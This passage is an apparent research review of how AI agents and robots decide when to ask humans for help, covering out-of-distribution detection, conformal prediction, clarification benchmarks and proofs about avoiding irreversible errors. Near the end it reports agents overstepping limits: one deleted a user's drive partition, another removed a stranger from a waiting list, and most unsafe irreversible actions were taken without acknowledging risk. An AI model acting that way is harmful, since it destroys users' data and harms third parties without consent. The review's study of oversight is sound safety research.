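Trinh and colleagues tested requests for help in a changed environment, using the CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin. They trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm). The expert it could ask was a second PPO agent, trained with moved coins. At each step of a test level, the first agent either acted by itself or asked the expert to choose that one action. Each experiment covered 1,000 randomly generated levels.

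The first five methods measured the agent's confidence in its next action. One used the probability of the most likely action, and another used the probability of the action the agent had picked. Two more used the logits of the same actions, which are the raw network outputs from which the probabilities are calculated. The fifth used entropy. With any of the five, the agent collected the coin more often than without help, even if it asked very rarely. The five methods did not differ significantly.

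However, the agent does not seem to have noticed the change. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds by percentile in the original levels. A threshold that would make the agent ask for help in 20% of steps there also made it ask in about 20% of steps in the new levels. If the agent had been less sure of itself in the new levels, it would have asked more often.

The agent also asked for help at the wrong time. Most requests came at the far right wall, where the coin had been during training, and the agent rarely asked when it came across the coin on the way. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have detected at the wall that the level was not ending as expected. In a game, the expert might still lead it back, but help comes too late if a household robot asks only after it has broken something.

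They next tried to detect unusual observations with Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which trains a network to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible. The further a new observation lands from the centre, the more unusual it is. A version that used raw game images did only slightly better than the confidence signals, possibly because a coin covers few pixels compared with the background and the monsters. A version that used internal features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of the agent's policy network, did clearly better.

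But an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, did as well as either version of Deep SVDD and significantly better than the confidence signals. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so many come while the expert can still steer the agent to the coin. The version with internal features also spread its requests across the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin, so its better results may not have come from recognizing anything unusual. Random requests are a useful control for any method of this kind, but Hoque and colleagues' ring experiment did not include them.

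### Why the agent did not notice the coin

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the test levels. Each chose only between the agent's action and the expert's. Neither would be usable in practice, because a designer can't normally train in the situations that will surprise the agent, but they give an idea of the upper limit. One received the game image and the other the agent's internal features:

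| What the policy received | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent | When it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps | When the coin appeared in the middle of the level |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps | Near ledges |

Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone. The requests in the first row depend on the coin, as they should, while those in the second row seem to depend on the landscape. In the levels used to train these policies, the coin was often on a ledge, so asking for help near ledges let the expert guide the agent's jump to the right place, whether or not the policy could tell where the coin was.

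Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all. PPO strengthens whatever helps the agent earn reward. In the original levels, the agent could earn the reward just by running to the wall, so training did not push the network to track the coin. This fits the earlier finding by Langosco and colleagues that the critic assigned high value to the wall whether or not a coin was there.

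The evidence is indirect, though. The features came from one late layer, and an earlier layer may still represent the coin. Training a small classifier on each layer to find the coin would be a more direct test.

If the inference is right, the agent can't detect the coin using a signal based on these features, whatever the threshold. The raw image contains the coin, but Deep SVDD had no information indicating that a few yellow pixels mattered more than an unusual background. The policy in the first row learned this from rewards in the new levels. The difficulty isn't limited to CoinRun, since Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments and found that none was consistently best.

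### Asking when progress stops

An agent can also look at its results instead of its confidence. A robot that has pulled at a cupboard ten times without moving the door has good reason to ask for help, even if it sees nothing unusual about the latch. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) applies this idea in a method called SPARQ. During training, SPARQ measures progress by the agent's average return or its distance from the goal. The agent asks if progress has clearly worsened or has not improved for a set number of steps. It can ask only while it has questions left in its budget, and it must wait a while after each one.

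They tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that learned to pick up a cube from random positions on a table, with a program as the expert:

| Rule for asking | Success | Questions per success | Return after charges for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0 | 91.1 |
| Always | 100% | 1.33 | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 0.66 | 192.4 |

SPARQ needed half as many questions as asking at every step, but asking at random needed slightly fewer still. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task was simple enough for help to be useful at almost any moment. Even the agent that asked at every step used only 1.33 questions per success, which implies that most attempts took one or two steps, too few for the timing of questions to matter much. The paper also reports faster and more stable learning with SPARQ than with random questions, but the evidence comes from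 one simulated task, and the paper leaves a study with repeated training runs to future work.

Lack of progress is a better sign that an agent lacks a capability than that it has the wrong goal. The robot at the push latch makes no progress, so SPARQ's rule would soon lead it to ask for help. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, moves steadily towards the wall, so a measure of progress based on its learned goal would give no warning. The true reward would reveal the problem only after the agent had missed the coin.

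### KnowNo turns scores into a set of options

Language models can plan a robot's next step from an instruction, but they may confidently pick the wrong one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic and a metal bowl are both on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
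2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probability for each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose among the remaining options. The person stops the robot if the right one is missing.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into sets with a known error rate. It needs $N$ calibration cases in which a person has already marked the right option. For each case $i$, the program calculates how far the right option's score $f(x_i)_{y_i}$ fell short of 1:

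$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

If the user accepts an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the program sorts these values from smallest to largest and sets $\hat q$ to the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$. In a new case, it keeps every option with a score of at least $1 - \hat q$.

Suppose the household robot has nine calibration cases, in which the right option scored 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The owner accepts an error rate of 20%. The position is $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, and the eighth-smallest value of $\kappa$ is 0.65, so the robot keeps options that score at least 0.35. It then receives two instructions:

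| Instruction | Cupboard | Open shelf | Dishwasher | Drawer | Not listed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the clean mug away" | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Two options remain, so the robot asks |
| "Put the dirty mug in the machine" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.02 | One option remains, so the robot acts |

The guarantee requires that the new case come from the same source as the nine old ones. Its $\kappa$ is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. When it is, the right option stays in the set, and a person who answers correctly will pick it.

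The argument holds even if the language model's scores are inaccurate. Poor scores lower the threshold, so more options remain and the planner asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the planner still reached its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

Nine cases would be too few in practice, because the 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have collected. Ren and colleagues used 400 and adjusted the threshold so that the target would hold with 99% probability for their particular set. Labelling took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. In multi-step tasks, each calibration case is a whole sequence, and its score is the lowest that any right option received in it. A threshold low enough for the hardest step also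 covers the easier ones, so the guarantee applies to the entire plan.

On real robots, Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of score until their total passes a set level. They tuned the simpler rule to choose the right plan about as often:

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort food by preference: KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
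| Sort food by preference: simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sort food by preference: no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks: KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen tasks: simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen tasks: no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than the simpler rule but still very frequently, partly because Ren and colleagues had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. In the kitchen tests, the robot had the right plan in 87% of cases but completed the task in 76%, because the guarantee covers only the choice of a step and assumes that the robot can carry it out. For example, KnowNo can't detect the error when a robot correctly chooses "open the cupboard" but then pulls at a push latch.

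A new home can also invalidate the guarantee for the choice itself. Suppose all nine calibration cases came from homes where mugs belong in cupboards, but the new owner keeps hers on an open shelf. For "put the clean mug away", the language model gives the cupboard 0.90 and the shelf 0.05. Only the cupboard reaches the threshold of 0.35, so the robot acts without asking and is wrong every time, despite its target of 80%. The rank argument no longer applies, because the right option's $\kappa$ of 0.95 comes from a different source than the earlier values. To restore the guarantee, someone would have to label new cases in the new home. Ren and colleagues expect future robots to collect calibration data with their own users. That would help until the household's habits changed.

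### Do language-model agents ask when information is missing?

In KnowNo, a program decides when to ask for help, but most agents built on language models must decide for themselves when to call a tool that contacts the user. Elfeki and colleagues found that leading models of early 2026 did far worse when they had to notice missing information. Their benchmark has 300 database query and software repair tasks. In each, people hid three to five necessary facts, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be, or added an ambiguity or contradiction. A language model played the human and answered only questions about one of these gaps.

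The table gives the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three attempts, and the share of gaps it closed by asking:

| Model | Database tasks: full information | Database tasks: must ask | Gaps closed | Software tasks: full information | Software tasks: must ask | Gaps closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
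| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

An agent succeeds only if it closes every gap in a task, so it can be moderately good at asking and still fail most of these tasks. The scores therefore understate how often the agents asked. If an agent closes each of four gaps with a probability of 61%, independently of the others, it closes all four in about 14% of attempts. It then succeeds at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to the 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

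The agents also couldn't solve the problem by asking everything at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 received only the task description for the database tasks, without access to the database, it closed 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. Most gaps became visible only once it had begun to work. To discourage indiscriminate questions, the main score combines precision (the share of questions that address a gap) with recall (the share of gaps closed):

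$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that closes four of five gaps with 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its F1 score is just 14.5%.

Models differ enormously in how often they ask. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted details from tasks that agents could otherwise do and gave them a simulated user to consult. These are the results on 100 versions of software tasks, where success again means at least one success in three attempts:

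| Model | Attempts with a question | Success without the option to ask | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

The one model that asked regularly gained 22 points. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, yet its score for partial progress rose by 7 points when it could, so small differences mean little here. On a set of tool-use tasks, all five models in the study asked in at least half of their attempts and gained between 21 and 32 points. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts at these tasks but gained only about half as much per question as the others.

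Deleting a detail sometimes did less harm than replacing it with a vague phrase, because agents noticed a complete gap more easily. After reading "the file", they often assumed they knew which file the user meant. Agents also asked more or less often depending on how the instructions described the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the user was a supervisor waiting to answer, but 124 when the user was a busy executive. Its gain in partial progress from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. A designer can therefore change how often an agent asks by changing one sentence, but fewer questions also meant less completed work.

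The harm from missing information depends on what is missing. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents without a clear goal often failed to finish, and agents that weren't clearly told the constraints were more likely to break them. Missing background information mainly made agents use more tokens (the small units of text that a language model processes), an average of 66,600 more, without improving their success.

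All of these experiments test incomplete instructions, which resemble an unclear goal more than a changed environment. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) comes closer to testing novelty, because something in the agent's working environment persistently blocks it. One open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, asked for human help in only 19.7% of these runs. Otherwise it tended to finish without verifying its work, often even though its record of the attempt contained all the evidence of a problem. The proposed remedy is a simple program that tracks failures and recovery attempts and shows the model the evidence when it makes a decision. Like SPARQ, this program relies on visible lack of success, so the model doesn't have to recognize on its own that the situation is unfamiliar.

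Figures from actual use are less discouraging, although they measure something else. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that its programming agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. But the most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The analysis counts the questions Claude Code asked, so it doesn't show how often the agent should have asked but didn't.

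### Learning which questions are worth asking

Training can improve these decisions. Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for a higher Ask-F1 score. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between database and software work. An agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it judged correctly whether a question was needed 83.95% of the time. Some methods in the paper's comparison asked at similar rates but differed substantially in accuracy.

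A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the agent does and the improvement outweighs the interruption. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar principle by having the agent ask only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and lead to better actions. Suppose the owner needs two minutes to find and move a misplaced mug and 20 seconds to answer a question. If the robot has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong place, it should ask, because guessing would take up a minute of her time on average. If the chance is 10%, the average falls to 12 seconds and the robot should go ahead without asking. This calculation requires an accurate estimate of the chance of error, which the CoinRun agent did not have.

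The person must also be able to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains software agents to ask for information that is likely to affect success and that a typical user would know. The owner can easily tell the robot where she wants her mugs. She probably doesn't know how much force the latch needs, though she could show the robot how to work it.

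## Can asking for help be proved safe?

Experiments show how often an agent asks for help at the right moment, but only in the situations researchers thought to test. A proof can cover situations nobody has seen, as long as its assumptions hold in them. Proofs are most valuable where an agent can make an irreversible error, because it then gets no second chance to learn when it should have asked.

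### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and then it can't go back.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two mirror-image worlds to explain why no algorithm can guarantee, without help, that an agent avoids traps, which are states that it can never leave and where it earns nothing. In one world, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action $b$ leads to a trap. In the other world, $a$ and $b$ swap roles. Suppose the agent's first action is $a$ with probability $p$. Over $T$ steps, its regret, the reward it loses compared with always taking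 the better action, is on average at least about $(1-p)T$ in one world and $pT$ in the other. Whatever $p$ is, one of these amounts is at least $T/2$, so the agent's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the worlds.

Most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error. Some assume that the agent is regularly reset to its starting state, and others assume that it can reach any state from any other. A less obvious approach measures regret only from the agent's current state, so an agent already in Hell has zero regret. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. DAgger's bound has a similar gap when errors are irreversible.

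### When every step carries a risk

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent ask an expert in any state. The expert shows the action they would take, and the agent takes it. The expert follows a fixed policy $\pi^e$, which need not be the best possible. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, and $\mu_t(s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids one at step $t$, if none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole task is the product

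$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(s_t, a_t)$$

Small risks compound in this product. An agent that avoids catastrophe with a probability of 99.9% at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, even though an average loss of 0.001 per step would count as excellent in an ordinary regret analysis. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore want the total gap between the expert's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's to approach zero as $T$ grows. The agent can achieve this because it sets its caution according to the length of the task. It never observes $\mu$, since in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

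To learn anything about states where it hasn't asked, the agent needs some link between states. Local generalization is the assumption that the expert's action for a similar state is almost as good as the expert's action for the present one:

$$\bigl|\mu_t(s, \pi^e(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^e(s'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a state where the agent already knows the expert's action, $\lVert s - s' \rVert$ is the distance between them, and $L$ is a constant. If $L = 0.5$ and the states are 0.02 apart, using the expert's action from $s'$ in $s$ adds at most one percentage point of risk. In an example from the 2025 paper, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a bad measure of similarity, and a better description of the spots would place them further apart.

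Local generalization alone does not guarantee safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even with a perfectly safe expert, an agent may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. Their proof divides a line of states into many short sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe, so the expert's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the next. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, which satisfies the inequality, but the agent takes it very often.

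For example, take $L = 1$, a million steps and 10,000 sections. The wrong action then has an average risk of 0.000025. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it has no answer for at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. That makes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, and the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The expert's policy must therefore be simple enough to learn. For example, the rule for doors might be "push if the gap beside the door is narrower than some width, otherwise pull", where the robot doesn't know the width. Either answer is possible for a single door, but no width makes the answer "pull" for the narrower of two gaps and "push" for the wider one. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of states for which the set can produce every pattern of answers, so here it is 1. The positive results require a finite VC dimension and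 states that don't cluster too tightly, because an adversary could otherwise keep presenting doors close to the unknown width. They can instead require a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes such an adversary can force.

### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a check for unfamiliar states. In the 2025 version, it works as follows:

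1. A default learner proposes an action. It keeps a weight for each policy that the expert might be following and lets these weights decide how likely each action is.
2. The agent searches its memory for the most similar state in which the expert took that same action.
3. If this state is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, or there is no such state, the agent asks. It copies the expert's action and stores it in memory together with the state.
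4. Otherwise, it carries out the default learner's proposal.
5. At random steps, about $k$ in the whole task, the agent asks in order to train the default learner. Policies that would have acted differently from the expert lose weight.

The search in step 2 covers only states where the expert took the action that the default learner now proposes. Suppose the robot has seen its owner push one latch and pull many ordinary doors. At another push latch, the default learner proposes pulling. The most similar state in memory is the first latch, but the search ignores it because the owner pushed there. If the most similar door that she pulled looks different enough from the new one, the robot asks for help.

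The default learner limits how often the agent's proposal differs from the expert's action, and the distance check limits how much harm each difference can do. If there are $R$ such differences, the total added risk is at most $L\varepsilon R$.

### From avoiding disaster to doing the job

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might achieve very little. The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether an agent with a single attempt could also earn high reward while needing less and less help. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that it could, using three reductions that each turn a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

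The method converts a learner that receives the right answer after every step into one that asks at only $k$ random steps out of $T$. Because the steps are random, the mistakes it discovers by asking are a fair sample of all its mistakes. If it asks at one step in 30 and discovers one mistake, it has probably made about 30.

The next reduction adds the distance check, which limits the total added risk to $L\varepsilon R$, as above.

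The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and divides its regret into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t^e, \pi^e(s_t^e)) - \sum_t r(s_t, \pi^e(s_t))\Bigr]}_{\text{being in worse states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t, \pi^e(s_t)) - \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Bigr]}_{\text{acting worse in those states}}$$

The states $s_t^e$ come from a separate run in which the expert controls every step. The first part includes the lasting harm from a smashed mug. Plaut and colleagues limit this part by noting that the agent never observes $\mu$, so its behaviour can't depend on $\mu$. The guarantee therefore holds for every $\mu$ that satisfies local generalization, including one that measures the chance of not ending up in worse states than the expert would. If the total added risk is at most $\delta$, the first part is at most $T\delta$ and the second at most $\delta$.

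This example leaves out constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, with each state described by a single number, the agent asks for help at about 31,600 random steps, and its proposals differ from the expert's actions about 32 times. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the total added risk is about 0.032. Multiplying this by the million steps gives a regret of about 32,000.

### The price of the guarantee

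In general, the bounds on regret and on the number of requests both grow in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the dimension of the state space, meaning how many numbers describe a state. The exponent is always below 1, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a request both approach zero. But the more numbers it takes to describe a state, the longer this takes:

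| Dimension $n$ | Exponent | Requests in a million steps | Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Steps until 1% of them have a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 31,600 | 0.001 | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 0.01 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 0.28 | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 | 0.87 | $10^{404}$ |

At ten actions a second, $10^8$ steps take about four months and $10^{12}$ steps take more than 3,000 years. The table leaves out constants and a factor of about $\log T$ in the regret bound, which is 14 for a million steps. Even for $n = 1$, including this factor would raise the bound from about 32,000 to 440,000, out of a maximum possible loss of a million.

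The exponent is so high because the agent must ask often enough to have an answer near every state. If answers may be at most 0.1 apart, ten are enough for a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube needs ten billion. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent for regret in 2012, in a setting where an agent can recover from every error, so irreversible errors may not be the reason the exponent is high. Plaut and colleagues expect that recorded demonstrations could greatly improve the bounds, because their agent starts with no data and learns only by asking. The 2025 result already improves on the 2024 algorithm, whose bound for $n = 1$ allows 100,000 requests in a million steps.

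### Three other kinds of guarantee

Kosoy gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the expert behaves. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis still on the list, the expert might take that action. If any hypothesis rules it out, the agent lets the expert act instead. The agent also removes hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

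If the expert never enters a trap and takes the best action at least some of the time, the agent's average loss compared with the best possible policy approaches zero, so the agent can end up better than the expert. For a horizon of a million steps, the bounds are about 32 requests for help and a regret of 31,600, ignoring constants. These constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, they multiply both figures by at least 1,000, and the regret bound is not useful until the horizon exceeds about a trillion steps.

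*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of hypotheses, which can include every world that a computer could simulate. The agent keeps the most likely hypotheses until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these hypotheses. It asks the expert for help when this worst case is worth nothing, or when the expert seems likely to do much better.

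They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. Suppose nobody has ever put a metal bowl in the microwave. One of the robot's hypotheses describes the true world, and another is identical except that all reward stops forever once metal goes in. The robot cannot tell which is true until someone puts metal in. If $\beta$ is high enough, the robot keeps considering the second hypothesis, so it either avoids the microwave or leaves the decision to its owner.

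The required $\beta$ can be very high. If the robot initially gives the true world a probability of 1% and the version where reward stops a probability of 0.1%, it needs $\beta = 0.99995$ to be 95% sure of never causing the event. Watching the expert for a while beforehand can reduce the required $\beta$. The theorem also applies to harmless unprecedented events, such as opening a push latch for the first time, so a very pessimistic robot would probably leave the first one to its owner.

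Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as the expert and that its probability of asking for help approaches zero. They don't prove how quickly either happens, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of hypotheses. The comparison with the expert also starts from the agent's current position, so an agent already stuck in a bad state it can't escape would still meet the standard. Only the theorem about unprecedented events helps prevent the agent from entering such a state.

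*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) considers a different kind of help, in which the agent specifies a policy and receives a record of what happens when someone or something follows it. This suits a simulator better than an owner, whose mugs could break in the process. For a large class of environments with traps, regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ and the number of recorded steps in proportion to $\log T$. For a million steps, these are 1,000 and about 14, ignoring constant factors. But the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that in the worst case both grow in proportion to $T$.

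| Guarantee | What the expert must provide | States | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | An action in any state | Infinitely many, with a distance between them | A learnable set of policies that includes the expert's |
| Kosoy | Safe actions only, and the best one some of the time | Finitely many | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth |
| Cohen and Hutter | An action in any state | No restriction | A possibly infinite list of hypotheses that includes the truth |
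| Maillard and colleagues | Trial runs of a policy that the agent specifies | Finitely many | No list of hypotheses |

### Is there a usable distance between states?

The 2025 algorithm doesn't need to know $L$ or have a full description of each state, but it must calculate the distance to the nearest relevant state without error. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of OOD states, which nobody has built.

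This assumption is the most likely to fail in trained networks. If the CoinRun agent's internal features leave out the coin, as Trinh and colleagues infer, then a level with a moved coin may be at distance zero from a familiar one, and the agent would run past the coin without asking. The theorem would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply, because local generalization rules out two states at distance zero that need actions with different risks. Comparing raw images instead would cause needless requests, for example because of a coloured lamp. Raw images also have many dimensions, with 16,384 in a black-and-white image of 128 by 128 pixels.

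The proof also requires the expert's policy to stay the same. It covers a door with a visibly new latch, because that is a state the robot hasn't seen. But if the owner decides in her second month that mugs belong on the open shelf, the kitchen looks the same, so the robot finds a familiar state in memory and goes to the cupboard without asking. The proof would cover this change only if the description of the state included her current wishes.

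### Is the expert right, and is there time to ask?

An agent that copies an expert's fatal error incurs zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application if no available expert is almost always safe. Cohen and Hutter add that a person may not recognize a dangerous sequence of actions, even if they would never carry it out. An agent that waits for the person to step in would then be less safe than one that copies what the person does. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, a wrong answer also affects later decisions, because the agent stores it and treats similar states as familiar.

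In the models of Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy, and Cohen and Hutter, the expert's action arrives in the same step as the request, so nothing changes while the agent waits. This is often realistic for software, since a file doesn't change while its owner reads a question. The difficulty with software agents is getting them to ask. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing the cache of one project. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Another agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what a booking system allowed it to do, and could not restore the person's place.

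*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 75% of the unsafe actions it identified were irreversible, and that agents took 97% of them without acknowledging any risk. An agent that asks for help only when it recognizes a danger would have missed nearly all of these. Noticing a mistake afterwards made little or no difference to recovery. In software engineering, agents recovered from their first mistake in 76% of cases whether or not they had noticed it. In computer use, they recovered in 18% of cases when they had noticed it and 16% when they hadn't. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later.

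Physical robots often have too little time to wait for help. At ten actions a second, a million steps take about 28 hours. If the owner needs four seconds to answer each of the 31,600 requests in the one-dimensional case, answering them will take about 35 hours, which is longer than the run itself. A robot holding a mug above a table can stand still while it waits. If a cloth is burning on the stove, standing still could be dangerous, so someone must decide beforehand what the robot should do until the answer comes.

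## Which benchmarks compare the methods, and what do they show?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing methods. To find out which kind of help works best in a new situation, researchers would have to put several agents through the same change, give each the same helper and score them by the same rules. Most existing benchmarks include either the change or the helper, but not both.

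NovGrid (Balloch and colleagues) and NovelGym (Goel and colleagues) change the environment but give the agent no help, and *NovelCraft* (2022) tests whether a program can detect and categorize novelties. Other benchmarks supply feedback on tasks that stay the same. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated teachers, while *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collects labels from real people. HIL-RM (published with GAINS by Zhang and colleagues) tests learning from takeovers. Only YRC-Bench (Danesh and colleagues) combines changed tasks with an expert.

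| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of change | Source of feedback | Does help lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovGrid | Navigation among doors, keys and lava | New rules or objects partway through training | None | No help available |
| NovelGym | Crafting a pogo stick in a grid world | New rules, objects or actions after training | None | No help available |
| *NovelCraft* | Detecting and sorting novelties in recorded scenes | New objects | None | No help available |
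| B-Pref | Simulated robotics | None | Programs with built-in flaws | No |
| Uni-RLHF | 30 tasks, including walking, Atari games and driving | None in the main experiments | About 100 paid workers | No |
| HIL-RM | Four simulated robot-arm tasks | Brief disturbances in one test | People choose when to step in, programs choose the actions | No, but takeovers per episode are limited |
| YRC-Bench | 19 navigation, video game and robot-arm tasks | Larger grids, harder levels, new shapes and colours | Programs | Yes, for every step the expert controls |

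### How NovGrid changes the rules

NovGrid is a layer of software around MiniGrid, a popular set of small grid worlds. MiniGrid rebuilds its grid at the start of every episode, and NovGrid uses that moment to introduce a novelty:

1. The researcher picks a novelty and the episode in which it should begin.
2. Until then, MiniGrid builds each grid as usual and the agent trains on it.
3. From the chosen episode on, NovGrid calls a different building routine, which produces a grid with the new rule or object.
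4. The agent receives no announcement and has to discover the change by acting.

The toolkit includes 11 sample novelties. Some change how objects work, such as which key opens a door. Others change the effects of the agent's actions. For example, a forward step may cover two squares, a command may work only after the agent repeats it, or carrying an object may change the agent's speed. The available actions and the observation size stay the same, so the agent can keep using the same network.

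In the standard example, the yellow key stops working and the blue one opens the door instead. Both keys look the same as before, so an agent that asks for help only when its observation is unfamiliar would not ask. It could detect the change only when the yellow key fails to open the door.

To test this change, Balloch and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 500,000 steps in a six-by-six grid and then swapped the keys. Immediately after the swap, the agent scored only 0.05 more than a random agent, which never reached the goal. It scored 0.22 after one more episode of learning and settled near 0.8 after about 300,000 further steps, below its level before the swap.

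The US defence research agency DARPA partly funded NovGrid, and its designers thank the metrics working group of SAIL-ON, DARPA's programme on novelty in open worlds. They also describe two games with a similar purpose. GNOME Monopoly introduces changes into a long strategic game with several players. Science Birds, a physics game in the style of Angry Birds, has shorter episodes and can change either the world or what the agent observes.

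### The changed key and the changed lava

Balloch later used NovGrid to compare three agents that had to recover on their own. They included PPO, which keeps learning from reward, and DreamerV2, which learns a neural network model of its environment and trains its policy only on experience simulated with that model.

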